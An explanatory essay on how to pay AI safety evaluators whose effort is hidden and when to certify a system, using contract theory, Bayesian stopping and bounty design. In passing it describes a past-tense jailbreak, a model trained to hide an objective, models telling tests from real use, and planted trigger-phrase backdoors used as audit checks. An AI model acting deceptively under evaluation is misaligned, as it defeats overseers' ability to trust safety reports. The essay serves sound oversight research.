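# Paying safety evaluators whose effort cannot be seen, and deciding when to stop testing and certify an AI system

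## Why is a clean safety report hard to trust?

AI safety evaluators search an AI system for dangerous capabilities and behaviours, usually before its developer releases it. Often a developer, regulator or insurer hires them and uses their report to decide whether to release the system or certify it as safe. Evaluators can demonstrate a danger they find, but a report that they found nothing reads the same whether they searched a safe system carefully or barely searched a dangerous one.

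Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how to pay for work the payer cannot watch, and sequential testing, a branch of statistics, studies when to stop collecting evidence and decide. Hired safety testing needs both, because pay affects how hard testers look, and how hard they look determines how much can be learned when they find nothing.

### Who searches, and what they can prove

In contract theory, the *principal* is the party who hires. Here that is a regulator, a developer or an insurer, who also decides whether to certify the AI system. An *evaluator* is a person or firm that the principal pays to search the system for dangerous flaws. Other people read the result too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable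 way to check that promised safeguards exist. It reports that most outside assessments currently rely on public information and public products. When a developer does open its non-public systems to an evaluator, it typically uses a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A reader of the finished report therefore seldom knows what the evaluators were paid, or what they would have been paid if they had found a flaw.

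The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, describes several ways to search for safety problems. Standardised tests give a system fixed tasks. In red-teaming, a group plays the adversary and adapts its attacks to the system. Bug bounty programmes reward people for finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Companies and governments base some of their most consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety problems that developers then addressed.

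In this argument, a *flaw* is a dangerous behaviour or capability that anyone can verify once an evaluator has shown it. For example, researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. An evaluator who discovers this can give the principal the sentence to try. Other dangers are harder to verify, such as a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand runs, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether red-teaming produces reproducible results at all. The definition leaves those cases out to keep the analysis simple.

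A *clean report* states that the evaluator found no flaw, so it gives the reader no failure to reproduce. The evaluator can supply logs and timesheets, but a reader without testing skill would struggle to tell whether the ten thousand prompts in a log were shrewd or dull. A principal with that skill would have had less need to hire an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", graded by the effort that goes into an audit, so that readers can see how much confidence it deserves. These levels would help a good deal with audits that are openly shallow, but less with audits that only appear thorough in their documentation. Brundage and colleagues also list keeping auditing from becoming a checkbox exercise among the urgent challenges.

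Bengio and colleagues warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", because bugs often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. A team may also have the access and resources but not use them, and readers of its report cannot see how much effort it made.

### Moral hazard

Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI system has a 20% chance of containing a flaw. A diligent evaluator spends effort worth $10,000 and, if the flaw exists, has a 50% chance of finding it (the *detection probability*), independent of whether other evaluators find it. An idle evaluator spends nothing and finds nothing. Releasing a flawed system causes a loss of $2 million. Evaluators are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average earnings and not about how much those earnings vary.

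Releasing this system untested carries an expected loss of $400,000. One diligent search has a 10% chance of catching a flaw (20% times 50%). If the principal then repairs the system or holds it back, the search saves $200,000 on average for $10,000 of effort, so she should want it done. If she offers a flat fee of $10,000, a diligent evaluator ends up with nothing after costs, while an idle one keeps the whole fee. With a $50,000 fee, the diligent evaluator keeps $40,000 and the idle one keeps $50,000. Raising the fee never closes the gap, because the idle evaluator always avoids the $10,000 cost of searching.

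Economists call this *moral hazard*, meaning that a hired party can save effort because the payer cannot see it. The classic treatment is Bengt Holmström's 1979 paper *Moral Hazard and Observability*. According to Social Science Space's account of his work, an employer who could watch an employee perfectly would reward work and punish shirking, but employers often see only the outcome. A contract that solves the problem must satisfy an *incentive constraint*, which requires that diligent work leave the evaluator at least as well off as idleness after counting the effort, and no flat fee does this.

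In the standard model, the principal cannot satisfy the constraint by threatening to fine the evaluator if a flaw surfaces after a clean report. The model assumes *limited liability*, which means the principal may pay an evaluator nothing but cannot take money from them. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, justify this rule by the unequal positions of the two parties and add that it excludes trivial but unrealistic solutions. In the example, a fine on the scale of the harm would be $2 million, charged to a firm that does $10,000 jobs.

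Without fines, the principal generally has to overpay. In a small example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent can idle at no cost, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. The probability of the best outcome is 5/6 with hard work, 1/2 with moderate work, and 0 with idling. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to work hard pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise. Under this contract, hard work earns 2.5 on average and moderate work earns 1.5, so each leaves the agent 0.5 after costs. If the payment were below 3, the agent would do better with less effort. The principal therefore pays an average of 2.5 for effort that costs 2. The extra 0.5 is a *rent*, meaning expected pay above the cost of the effort, which the principal gives up because the effort is hidden.

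Real evaluators also care about their reputations and about the danger itself, so some would search hard even for a flat fee, but the principal cannot tell which ones. Tying pay to verified flaws can restore diligence, but it means paying evaluators a rent, meaning more than is needed to compensate them for their effort. This section first considers how much the strength of the evidence depends on that diligence.

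### What diligent evaluators can establish

Write p for the prior probability of a flaw, that is, the probability before any testing, d for the detection probability, and n for the number of clean reports. If the system has a flaw, one diligent evaluator misses it with probability 1 − d, and n independent evaluators all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If the system has no flaw, all n reports are certain to be clean, because an evaluator cannot produce a verifiable flaw that does not exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

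probability of a flaw after n clean reports = p(1 − d)ⁿ / (1 − p + p(1 − d)ⁿ).

The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and everyone missed it. The denominator is the chance of n clean reports for any reason. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 systems like the one in the example, 200 have a flaw and 800 do not. One diligent search of each system catches 100 of the 200 flawed ones. That leaves 900 systems with a clean report, of which 100, or 11.1%, are flawed. A second search catches 50 more, leaving 50 flawed systems among the 850 with clean reports.

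| Clean reports from diligent evaluators | Probability that a flaw remains |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.78% |
| 6 | 0.39% |

Each clean report cuts the probability of a remaining flaw roughly in half, but no number of reports brings it to zero. A principal therefore needs a *safety standard*, the highest such probability at which she may issue a certificate. In the example, five clean reports are enough to meet a standard of 1%.

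The detection probability d can be below 1 through no fault of the evaluators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it, then asked several teams who did not know the objective to find it. Several teams succeeded, relying heavily on samples of the training data, but the team without access to the data failed. So d depends on what evaluators get to see as well as how hard they try, and a principal who grants poor access should use a low d in the formula even for evaluators she trusts completely.

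### What hidden idleness does to the evidence

The table applies when every evaluator works. If each one instead works only half the time, independently of the others, the chance that a given evaluator finds an existing flaw drops from 50% to 25%. The formula still holds with d = 0.25, but the principal now needs 12 clean reports instead of 5 to get below 1%. She can get there by hiring more evaluators, though this is expensive.

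Suppose next that the evaluators either all work or all idle, with equal probability. Each evaluator is still diligent half the time, so a principal who looked at them one by one would notice no difference, but their reports taken together provide quite different evidence.

| Clean reports | All diligent | Each idle half the time, independently | Even chance that all idle together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
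| 1 | 11.1% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 12.3% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| 12 | 0.006% | 0.79% | 11.1% |

The last column never falls below 11.1%, however many evaluators the principal hires. Suppose half of the 1,000 systems go to idle groups. These groups receive 400 safe systems and 100 flawed ones, and return clean reports on all 500. The diligent groups receive the same mixture and, if they are large enough, catch practically all of their 100 flawed systems. That leaves about 900 systems with clean reports, and the 100 flawed systems that the idle groups passed make up 11.1% of them. More reports from the idle groups would not remove any of these flawed systems.

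Paying a hundred evaluators a flat $10,000 each would cost her a million dollars and leave her with the same belief she could have reached by hiring one evaluator she knew to be diligent.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the general effect of a hidden fault that all observations share. In one example, witnesses view a police line-up. Earlier experiments had found that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimated that a witness picks an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous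 witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

In the line-up, confidence in the suspect's guilt rises and then falls as more witnesses agree, because honest witnesses miss a guilty person so often that a long unanimous run suggests bias. With safety reports, the probability that the system is safe only levels off. Diligent evaluators always return clean reports on a safe system, so a long clean run gives the principal little reason for suspicion, though it also gives her little reassurance. In the example, her estimate of the chance that the whole group idled rises only from 50% to 55.6% and stays there.

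The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, used the same arithmetic. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they later combined this and other failed searches into a map of where the wreck might lie. They multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to total one.

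That chance was hard to estimate. Stone and colleagues estimated that the sensors had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range. Each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would detect at least one with probability 0.92. If both survived or both failed, the probability was 0.72. Stone and colleagues thought the second case more likely and settled on 0.77. They had less confidence in the search during the first six days, when aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris and found none. They put a 70% probability on that search having been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us", so its failure could reduce the weight of any location by at most 30% before rescaling.

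Even so, they doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. A renewed undersea search found the wreck after one week, in April 2011, in an area where the second map showed a high probability. The ships had covered that area thoroughly in 2009. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

The searchers had not been idle, and their sensors may have been as good as everyone thought. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says the ships would very likely have detected working beacons. But the 31 days of silence were evidence that the wreck lay elsewhere only if the beacons were working, and they were not. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that the later searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed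 the area was clear because somebody had already searched it. In hindsight, Stone and colleagues recommend estimating the wreck's location and the state of the beacons jointly. The example of the 1,000 systems above uses the same approach, in which the principal has to ask at the same time whether there is a flaw and whether anybody was looking.

With evaluators, common idleness is a more natural worry than independent idleness. Independent idleness comes from causes particular to one evaluator, such as a firm being short of staff this month. But evaluators on the same contract have the same incentives, so if idleness pays best for one, it pays best for all. Under a flat fee, with evaluators who care only about money, the chance that they all idle is one rather than a half, and the probability of a flaw stays at 20% after any number of clean reports. Evaluators can share other failings as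 well. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could mislead a whole panel of diligent evaluators at once, and better pay would not obviously help.

If c is the chance that the whole group idles, the probability of a flaw cannot fall below pc / (1 − p + pc). The example can meet a 1% standard only if c is below about 4%. Hiring more evaluators on the same terms does not change c. To lower c, the principal has to change what evaluators earn for searching and for not searching, or independently check that they searched.

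## What should an evaluator be paid for finding a flaw?

A *bounty* is a payment that the principal makes only for a verified flaw. In the example, an idle evaluator never finds a flaw and so never earns the bounty. A diligent evaluator earns it if the system has a flaw and the search finds it. Write b for the probability of a flaw given the clean reports so far and k for the cost of diligence, and keep d for the detection probability. Diligent work earns b × d × bounty on average, and the incentive constraint requires this to cover k:

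smallest bounty = k / (b × d).

The first evaluator has a 10% chance of earning the bounty, so it must be at least $100,000 to cover $10,000 of effort. If the first report is clean, b falls to 11.1%. The second evaluator then has a 1 in 18 chance of finding a flaw, so the bounty must rise to $180,000.

| Clean reports so far | Probability of a flaw | Chance that the next search finds it | Smallest bounty | Expected payment |
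| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 1 in 18 | $180,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1 in 34 | $340,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1 in 66 | $660,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1 in 130 | $1,300,000 | $10,000 |

The expected payment stays at $10,000 because the prize is inversely proportional to the chance of winning it. The effort also costs $10,000, so the evaluator earns no rent, and the principal pays on average what she would pay if she could observe the effort. Limited liability does not force her to overpay in this version of the example, because an evaluator who idles earns nothing.

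At $100,000, the first evaluator is indifferent between working and idling. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, since a slightly higher payment would make working the better choice. Assuming that both parties agree on the odds of a flaw is riskier. An evaluator who puts them at 19% expects to earn $9,500 and idles, but the principal still counts the clean report as evidence. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts are sensitive to small errors of this kind. A bounty of $125,000 would keep the evaluator working even if they put the odds as low as 16%, and would add only $2,500 to the expected payment.

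### Problems with a growing prize

A limit on what a principal can pay also limits how long she can keep evaluators working. If her limit is $500,000, nobody works once the probability of a flaw falls below 4%. In the example, that happens after three clean reports, and any later report gives her no information. Few actual prizes come near the amounts at the bottom of the table. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes one of the larger ones, for exceptional weaknesses in the company's software. In the example, $172,000 would be enough for the first search but $8,000 too little for the second.

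The principal could insure against having to pay, perhaps for not much more than the expected payment of $10,000. The evaluator's risk is harder to remove. A firm that took a hundred independent jobs on the terms in the last row would spend $1 million on effort and have a 46% chance of earning nothing. The example assumes that evaluators are indifferent to risk, but a real firm with salaries to pay would want much more than the formula gives it.

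Large prizes also attract false claims, which take little effort to write and which someone has to check. Verification should catch them, but if one in a thousand slips through, submitting a false claim is worth $100 on average when the bounty is $100,000 and $1,300 when it is $1.3 million. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, started a bounty in 2019 and ended it in January 2026. The project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he wanted fewer bad reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

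*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how the platforms that run bounty programmes have responded to large numbers of AI-generated reports. Some cap the number of submissions or ban repeat offenders. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. The deposit works as a small fine for false claims, which limited liability would otherwise prevent.

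These rules can also deter the people the principal wants. If a rule costs every evaluator $2,000 on joining, the formula multiplies that cost along with the cost of searching, so the first bounty rises to $120,000 and the fifth to $1.56 million. If the $2,000 is instead the cost of a working demonstration, which evaluators prepare only after finding something, each bounty rises by just $2,000. In a numerical example from Oyama and colleagues, rules that make participation costlier cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The software company's total costs rise by about 9% if processing reports costs it nothing, because attackers find more of the bugs first, but the rules save it money above a certain processing cost. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their model contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the rules' main intended benefit.

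Verifying a flaw does not show how the evaluator learned of it. An employee of the developer who knows of a flaw can tell an evaluator and share the prize. The principal then pays for a search that nobody made, though she does learn of a real danger. It would be worse if the employee created the flaw so that the evaluator could report it. An engineer who would not risk a career for half of a $100,000 prize might risk it for half of a $1.3 million prize.

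Evaluators can also collude with each other, and a growing prize gives them a reason to. The first evaluator to find the flaw can claim $100,000. If they instead file a clean report and tip off the second evaluator, the two can share $180,000. A principal can try to keep evaluators from learning who else she has hired, or forbid them to talk to each other. OpenAI (2026) selects applicants for its bounty on biological risks and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement would forbid the tip, but the principal would have trouble proving that anyone had given it.

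### Flaws found by luck

So far an idle evaluator has found nothing. In practice someone who runs a few obvious prompts, or an off-the-shelf tool, will sometimes hit on a flaw. Let g be the probability that an idle evaluator finds an existing flaw. Idling now earns b × g × bounty on average, and the bounty must cover the cost of diligence out of the difference that diligence makes:

smallest bounty = k / (b × (d − g)).

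If g is 25%, the first bounty doubles to $200,000. A diligent evaluator still has a 10% chance of earning it, so expected pay is $20,000, of which $10,000 covers the effort and $10,000 is rent. The evaluator could have had that second $10,000 without working, since an idle evaluator has a 5% chance of earning $200,000. In general,

expected pay = k × d / (d − g), and rent = k × g / (d − g).

Neither expression contains b, so the rent on each search stays the same even though the bounty grows with each clean report. The rent depends heavily on how much more likely a diligent evaluator is to find a flaw than an idle one. If an idle evaluator finds an existing flaw 40% of the time, the first bounty must be $500,000, and $40,000 of the $50,000 expected payment is rent. Dütting and colleagues give a corresponding rule for teams, in which each member's pay is their cost divided by what their work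 adds to the chance of success.

The principal should therefore compare the expected payment with what diligence adds. With g at 25%, an idle evaluator already saves her $100,000 on average, provided she pays enough for the evaluator to report a lucky find. Diligence saves another $100,000, which is still well worth the expected payment of $20,000. She can also lower the rent by doing the easy checks herself before she hires anyone, so that an idle evaluator is less likely to find a flaw by luck.

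### Flat fees and payments for silence

A principal who dislikes huge prizes might add a flat fee to the bounty. The fee may persuade a firm to take the job, but it doesn't make the firm more diligent, with or without a bounty.

Paying for a clean report weakens the incentive to search. Suppose the principal offers $100,000 for a flaw and $10,000 for a clean report, and idle evaluators find nothing. An idle evaluator collects $10,000 for certain. A diligent one expects $10,000 from the bounty and $9,000 from the clean-report payment, which leaves $9,000 after the $10,000 cost of effort. To restore diligence, the principal must raise the bounty to $110,000. She then pays $20,000 on average, when the $100,000 bounty alone would have bought the same search for $10,000.

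An idle evaluator gives a clean report 100% of the time and a diligent one 90% of the time, so paying for clean reports rewards the wrong behaviour. Dütting and colleagues state the general principle that, when an agent has only two possible actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome whose probability rises by the largest factor when the agent works. Similarly, *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) finds that the cheapest contract for a fixed series of tasks pays a large amount only if every task succeeds. Paying for a clean report can motivate effort only if other evidence shows that the evaluator worked, such as a deliberately planted flaw that they caught, an idea that *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) studies.

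### When evaluators choose how hard to work

The example treats diligence as all or nothing, at a cost of $10,000, but most testers can also do part of the work. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) works out the best pay when effort can take any value from nothing to a maximum. A buyer hires an expert to look for hard evidence on a question with two possible answers. The expert chooses which answer to try to prove and how hard to try, and the buyer sees neither choice. The expert can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, and payments cannot be negative. Effort is measured by the chance of finding the evidence if it exists, and its cost rises with the square of that chance.

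These assumptions fit hired safety testing fairly well, except that the expert in Zou's model can prove either answer, while a safety evaluator can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none. The contract that fits this case most closely rewards evidence for one answer only.

Zou first supposes that the buyer knows the expert's initial opinion. When effort is hidden, the buyer must pay on average twice what the effort costs, so he buys half as much as he would if he controlled the search. To see why, suppose that a chance q of finding an existing flaw costs $40,000 × q², so that a 50% chance costs $10,000 as before. The evaluator raises q until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to expected winnings. With a $100,000 bounty and a 20% chance that a flaw exists, the evaluator stops at q = 25%. Raising q to 50% requires a $200,000 bounty, which makes the expected pay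 $20,000 for $10,000 of effort.

The last unit of effort costs the evaluator the most. A bounty large enough to induce it pays the same rate for all the earlier, cheaper effort, and the excess over the evaluator's cost is rent. In the all-or-nothing version, the evaluator spends either $10,000 or nothing, so there is no cheaper effort to overpay. The bounty only has to cover the total, so the evaluator earns no rent, and hiding the effort does not reduce the amount the principal wants to buy. Real testing probably combines the two cases, because a team needs time to learn a system before it can attack it, and every hour after that is optional.

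The figure is exactly half because cost rises with the square of effort. If cost rose with the cube, the same calculation would give about 58%. The one-half figure also applies only when the principal would buy less than the maximum effort even if she could watch it. With $2 million at stake and a 20% chance of a flaw, the principal in the dollar version would buy the most thorough search available whether or not she could watch it, and hidden effort would double her bill.

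In Zou's main result, the expert's initial opinion is private, and the buyer can do no better than to post fixed rewards for evidence, whatever the expert says beforehand, and pay nothing if the expert presents none. If searching takes little effort, the buyer rewards evidence for both answers equally. If it takes a lot, the buyer rewards only evidence for one answer, and some experts who already strongly expect that answer earn the reward without changing what the buyer does. Experts search where they are likely to be paid, but the buyer gains most from evidence that overturns the buyer's existing belief.

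### Pay that sends evaluators to the wrong flaws

The same conflict arises when a system has more than one kind of flaw. Suppose a system may have a serious flaw and also has many minor ones, and an evaluator who spends $10,000 of effort looking for minor flaws finds one 90% of the time. The evaluator only has time to look for one kind. If the principal pays $100,000 for any flaw, looking for minor flaws earns $90,000 on average and looking for the serious one earns $10,000. Evaluators will work hard at finding minor flaws, and the principal will learn very little from their reports about the serious one.

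*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the theory for an agent who divides attention among several tasks, where giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. The agent's pay then affects which tasks the agent works on as well as how hard the agent works. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

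They conclude that a principal can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by paying less for a competing task. If she offers $20,000 for a minor flaw, looking for one is worth $18,000 on average, so the bounty for the serious flaw must be at least $180,000 to compete. After one clean report on the serious flaw, that minimum rises to $324,000. If she cuts the minor bounty to $10,000, looking for minor flaws is no longer worth the effort, and the serious bounty can go back to $100,000 for the first evaluator.

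Severity tiers apply this idea. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a software company that sets separate bounties for severe and non-severe bugs. Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% in the highest tier, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that it received more high-value bugs afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. By July 2026 OpenAI had raised the single-prompt reward to $50,000 for newer models.

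Each of the two 2025 prizes went only to the first person to succeed. This stops evaluators from collecting on known flaws, but it also lowers each one's chance of being paid when many search at once. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a related rule in another OpenAI programme, which excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known. That rule also reduces the rent from luck, since the flaws it excludes are mostly those an evaluator would find without effort.

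Under tiers and novelty rules, the principal judges which flaws are serious and which are new, and she saves money by judging harshly. If evaluators expect her to reject one in five genuine serious flaws, she has to raise the first bounty from $100,000 to $125,000 to give them the same incentive. She can reassure them by publishing the criteria in advance or letting someone else apply them.

Some valuable work cannot go on a price list because nobody can verify it. OpenAI's programme requires that certain attacks on its agents succeed at least half the time, which makes claims easy to check but gives evaluators no reason to look for an attack that works once in ten thousand attempts. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an extreme case of this problem, in which a client can measure whether a building contractor's work is on time but not whether it is careful, and gets nothing of value without care.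 The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's attention away from care.

That seems to contradict the finding that flat fees buy no effort, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people will do some work without extra pay and divide it as the client asks, while the evaluators in the example dislike all effort and care only about money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption often fits a real safety researcher better, and a large bounty on one kind of flaw might then do harm by pulling that researcher away from more important questions.

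Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting the work, giving easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker ones. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes his move from models of performance pay alone to ones in which firms also use non-financial tools such as this division of work. A principal could offer outsiders bounties for flaws they can demonstrate, and pay a salaried team to study rare or ambiguous behaviour. Because the team would earn a flat fee, the principal would need some other reason to believe that it had searched.

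## How can an evaluator be paid for careful work that finds nothing?

An evaluator who carefully searches a safe system earns nothing from a bounty, which is why the prize has to grow with every report that finds no flaws. To reward the search itself, the principal needs evidence that it took place. She can plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it, have someone else repeat the search, wait to see whether flaws appear after deployment, or check the evaluator's work records.

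### Planted flaws

A *planted flaw* is a flaw that the principal puts into the system on purpose. She might train a language model to give dangerous instructions whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase. Suppose she always plants one flaw, tells the evaluators so, and makes it as hard to find as a real one. A diligent evaluator then finds it 50% of the time, and an idle one never does. A $20,000 bonus for finding it earns the diligent evaluator $10,000 on average, which just covers the effort.

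The expected payment is the same as with a bounty on the real flaw. But the planted flaw certainly exists, so the bonus stays at $20,000 however safe the system looks. A bounty on the real flaw would have to be $1.3 million for the fifth evaluator, after four clean reports. The principal should still pay something for real flaws, or evaluators have no reason to report them. If she offers the same prize for either kind of flaw, the first evaluator wins 0.6 prizes on average, so a prize of $16,667 is enough. The required prize rises with each clean report but never reaches $20,000.

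The principal can also use planted flaws to judge how much to trust a clean report. When the evaluators either all worked or all idled, with equal probability, five clean reports left an 11.4% chance of a flaw, and more reports barely helped. If each of the five also looks for a planted flaw and at least one finds it, the group was working, and the chance of a real flaw drops to 0.78%. If nobody finds it, the group was almost certainly idle, because five diligent evaluators would all miss it only once in 32 times. The chance of a real flaw then rises to 19.5%, close to where it started.

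The share of planted flaws that evaluators find over many jobs gives a rough estimate of the detection probability. If 10 out of 20 evaluators find their planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. The principal needs 11 clean reports to meet a 1% standard if the probability is 27%, but only three if it is 73%.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* models a bug bounty in which a company with a fixed prize budget invites researchers to look for bugs. Each researcher privately knows their own cost of searching and decides whether to take part. They may find real bugs, which exist only with some probability, and planted bugs, whose difficulty the company chooses. If several researchers find the same bug, one of them is chosen at random to receive the prize. A planted bug helps the company only by attracting searchers, so one is enough. Prize money for a harder planted bug would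 attract more researchers if the company moved it to the easiest one.

Planting a bug helps whenever the company wants more researchers to search than it can attract by spending its whole budget on prizes for real bugs. In the paper's example, each of two researchers has a search cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A real bug exists with probability 50%, a researcher who searches finds it with probability 50%, and finding it is worth 2 to the company. With a budget of 0.5, the company gains 0.088 on average without a planted bug and 0.111 with one. Once the budget passes about 0.94, prizes for real bugs attract enough researchers and planting adds nothing.

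### Where planted flaws fail

The best planted bug in that model is one that every searcher finds, because anyone who searches at all searches fully, but real evaluators can do a quick pass instead. Suppose a quick pass costs $2,000 and finds an easy planted flaw 90% of the time but a real flaw only 10% of the time. A full search costs $10,000 and finds the planted flaw 95% of the time and a real one 50% of the time. Spending the extra $8,000 raises the evaluator's chance of earning the bonus by only five percentage points, so the bonus would have to be $160,000 to make a full search worthwhile. With a smaller bonus, evaluators do the quick pass. If the principal then mistakes their 90% success rate on the planted flaw for their chance of finding a real one, two clean reports seem to leave a 0.25% chance of a flaw, when the actual chance is 16.8%.

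The principal needs to know what real flaws look like to make the planted one harder to find. She can imitate flaws that evaluators have found before, but she is likely to be most worried about kinds nobody has thought of. If she plants similar flaws in system after system, evaluators will learn her habits and may end up building tools that find odd trigger phrases and little else. She also has to remove the flaw before release. If she instead trains it into a copy, the evaluators will test a slightly different system from the one people will use.

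One planted flaw is enough only when evaluators cannot stop partway, because an evaluator who finds it early has little left to earn by continuing. Suppose a search has two halves costing $5,000 each, and each half gives a 25% chance of finding the planted flaw and the same chance of finding a real one. Half of the evaluators who report the planted flaw will have found it in the first half and stopped, so evaluators who report it had, on average, a 37.5% chance of catching a real flaw. Those who never found it searched to the end and had a 50% chance. So, provided everybody started work, a clean report from an evaluator who found the planted flaw is weaker evidence than one from an evaluator who did not. If the principal instead planted ten flaws that evaluators find independently of each other, and paid $3,000 for each one found, about 98% of evaluators would have reason to finish, but her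 expected payment would rise from $10,000 to $15,000.

Evaluators have to trust that the flaw exists, since a principal could save money by promising a bonus for a flaw she never planted. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests using a notary, or a cryptographic commitment, in which she publishes a scrambled record of the flaw before the search and unlocks it afterwards. Until then, evaluators cannot read the record, and she cannot alter it. A zero-knowledge proof would let evaluators confirm at the start that the flaw exists without learning where it is, but such proofs are still difficult to produce for practical software. The paper also proposes using planted bugs to sort submissions, because research it cites found that fewer than a quarter of submissions on major bounty platforms were valid. A company could begin with reports from people who had also found the planted bug, which might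 have helped a project like curl.

### Checking one evaluator against another

A second evaluator can partly replace a planted flaw. Suppose the principal pays the first evaluator a fee unless the second finds a flaw that the first one missed. An idle first evaluator loses the fee 10% of the time, since a flaw exists with probability 20% and the second evaluator finds it half the time. A diligent one loses it 5% of the time. Diligence costs the evaluator $10,000 and raises the chance of payment by five percentage points, so the fee must be $200,000 to make the effort worthwhile. The diligent evaluator collects it 95% of the time, so the expected payment is $190,000, of which $180,000 is rent. The search saves the principal $200,000 on average, so nearly all of the benefit goes to the evaluator.

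Write s for the chance that a missed flaw later comes to light, which is 50% here. Then

smallest fee = k / (b × d × s).

Like the bounty, the fee rises as b falls, reaching $360,000 after one clean report. But an idle evaluator, who would never win a bounty, collects this fee nine times out of ten. The second evaluator's report distinguishes work from idleness only when there is a flaw to find, and a bounty would then have rewarded the work for far less money.

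The two evaluators could also collude. The second evaluator, who searches after the first reports no flaws, needs a bounty of $180,000. If the second finds a flaw, the first stands to lose $200,000 and can offer the second $190,000 to keep quiet. Both would then be $10,000 better off than if the flaw were reported, and the system would be released with the flaw.

Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, found a way to make duplicate work much cheaper. In their example, a website hires online workers to decide whether uploaded images are obscene. Looking at an image costs a worker $0.02 of effort. Since 95% of images are acceptable, a worker who answers "acceptable" without looking agrees with a diligent colleague 95% of the time. Looking raises that to 100%. If workers are paid only when they agree, each must earn $0.40 per image for the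 extra five points to be worth $0.02, so the website pays $0.80 for the pair. If each worker instead handles ten images and loses all the pay over a single mismatch, a worker who guesses has to be lucky repeatedly to get paid. The cost falls to just under $0.10 per image, partly because the website then needs to duplicate only some of the images.

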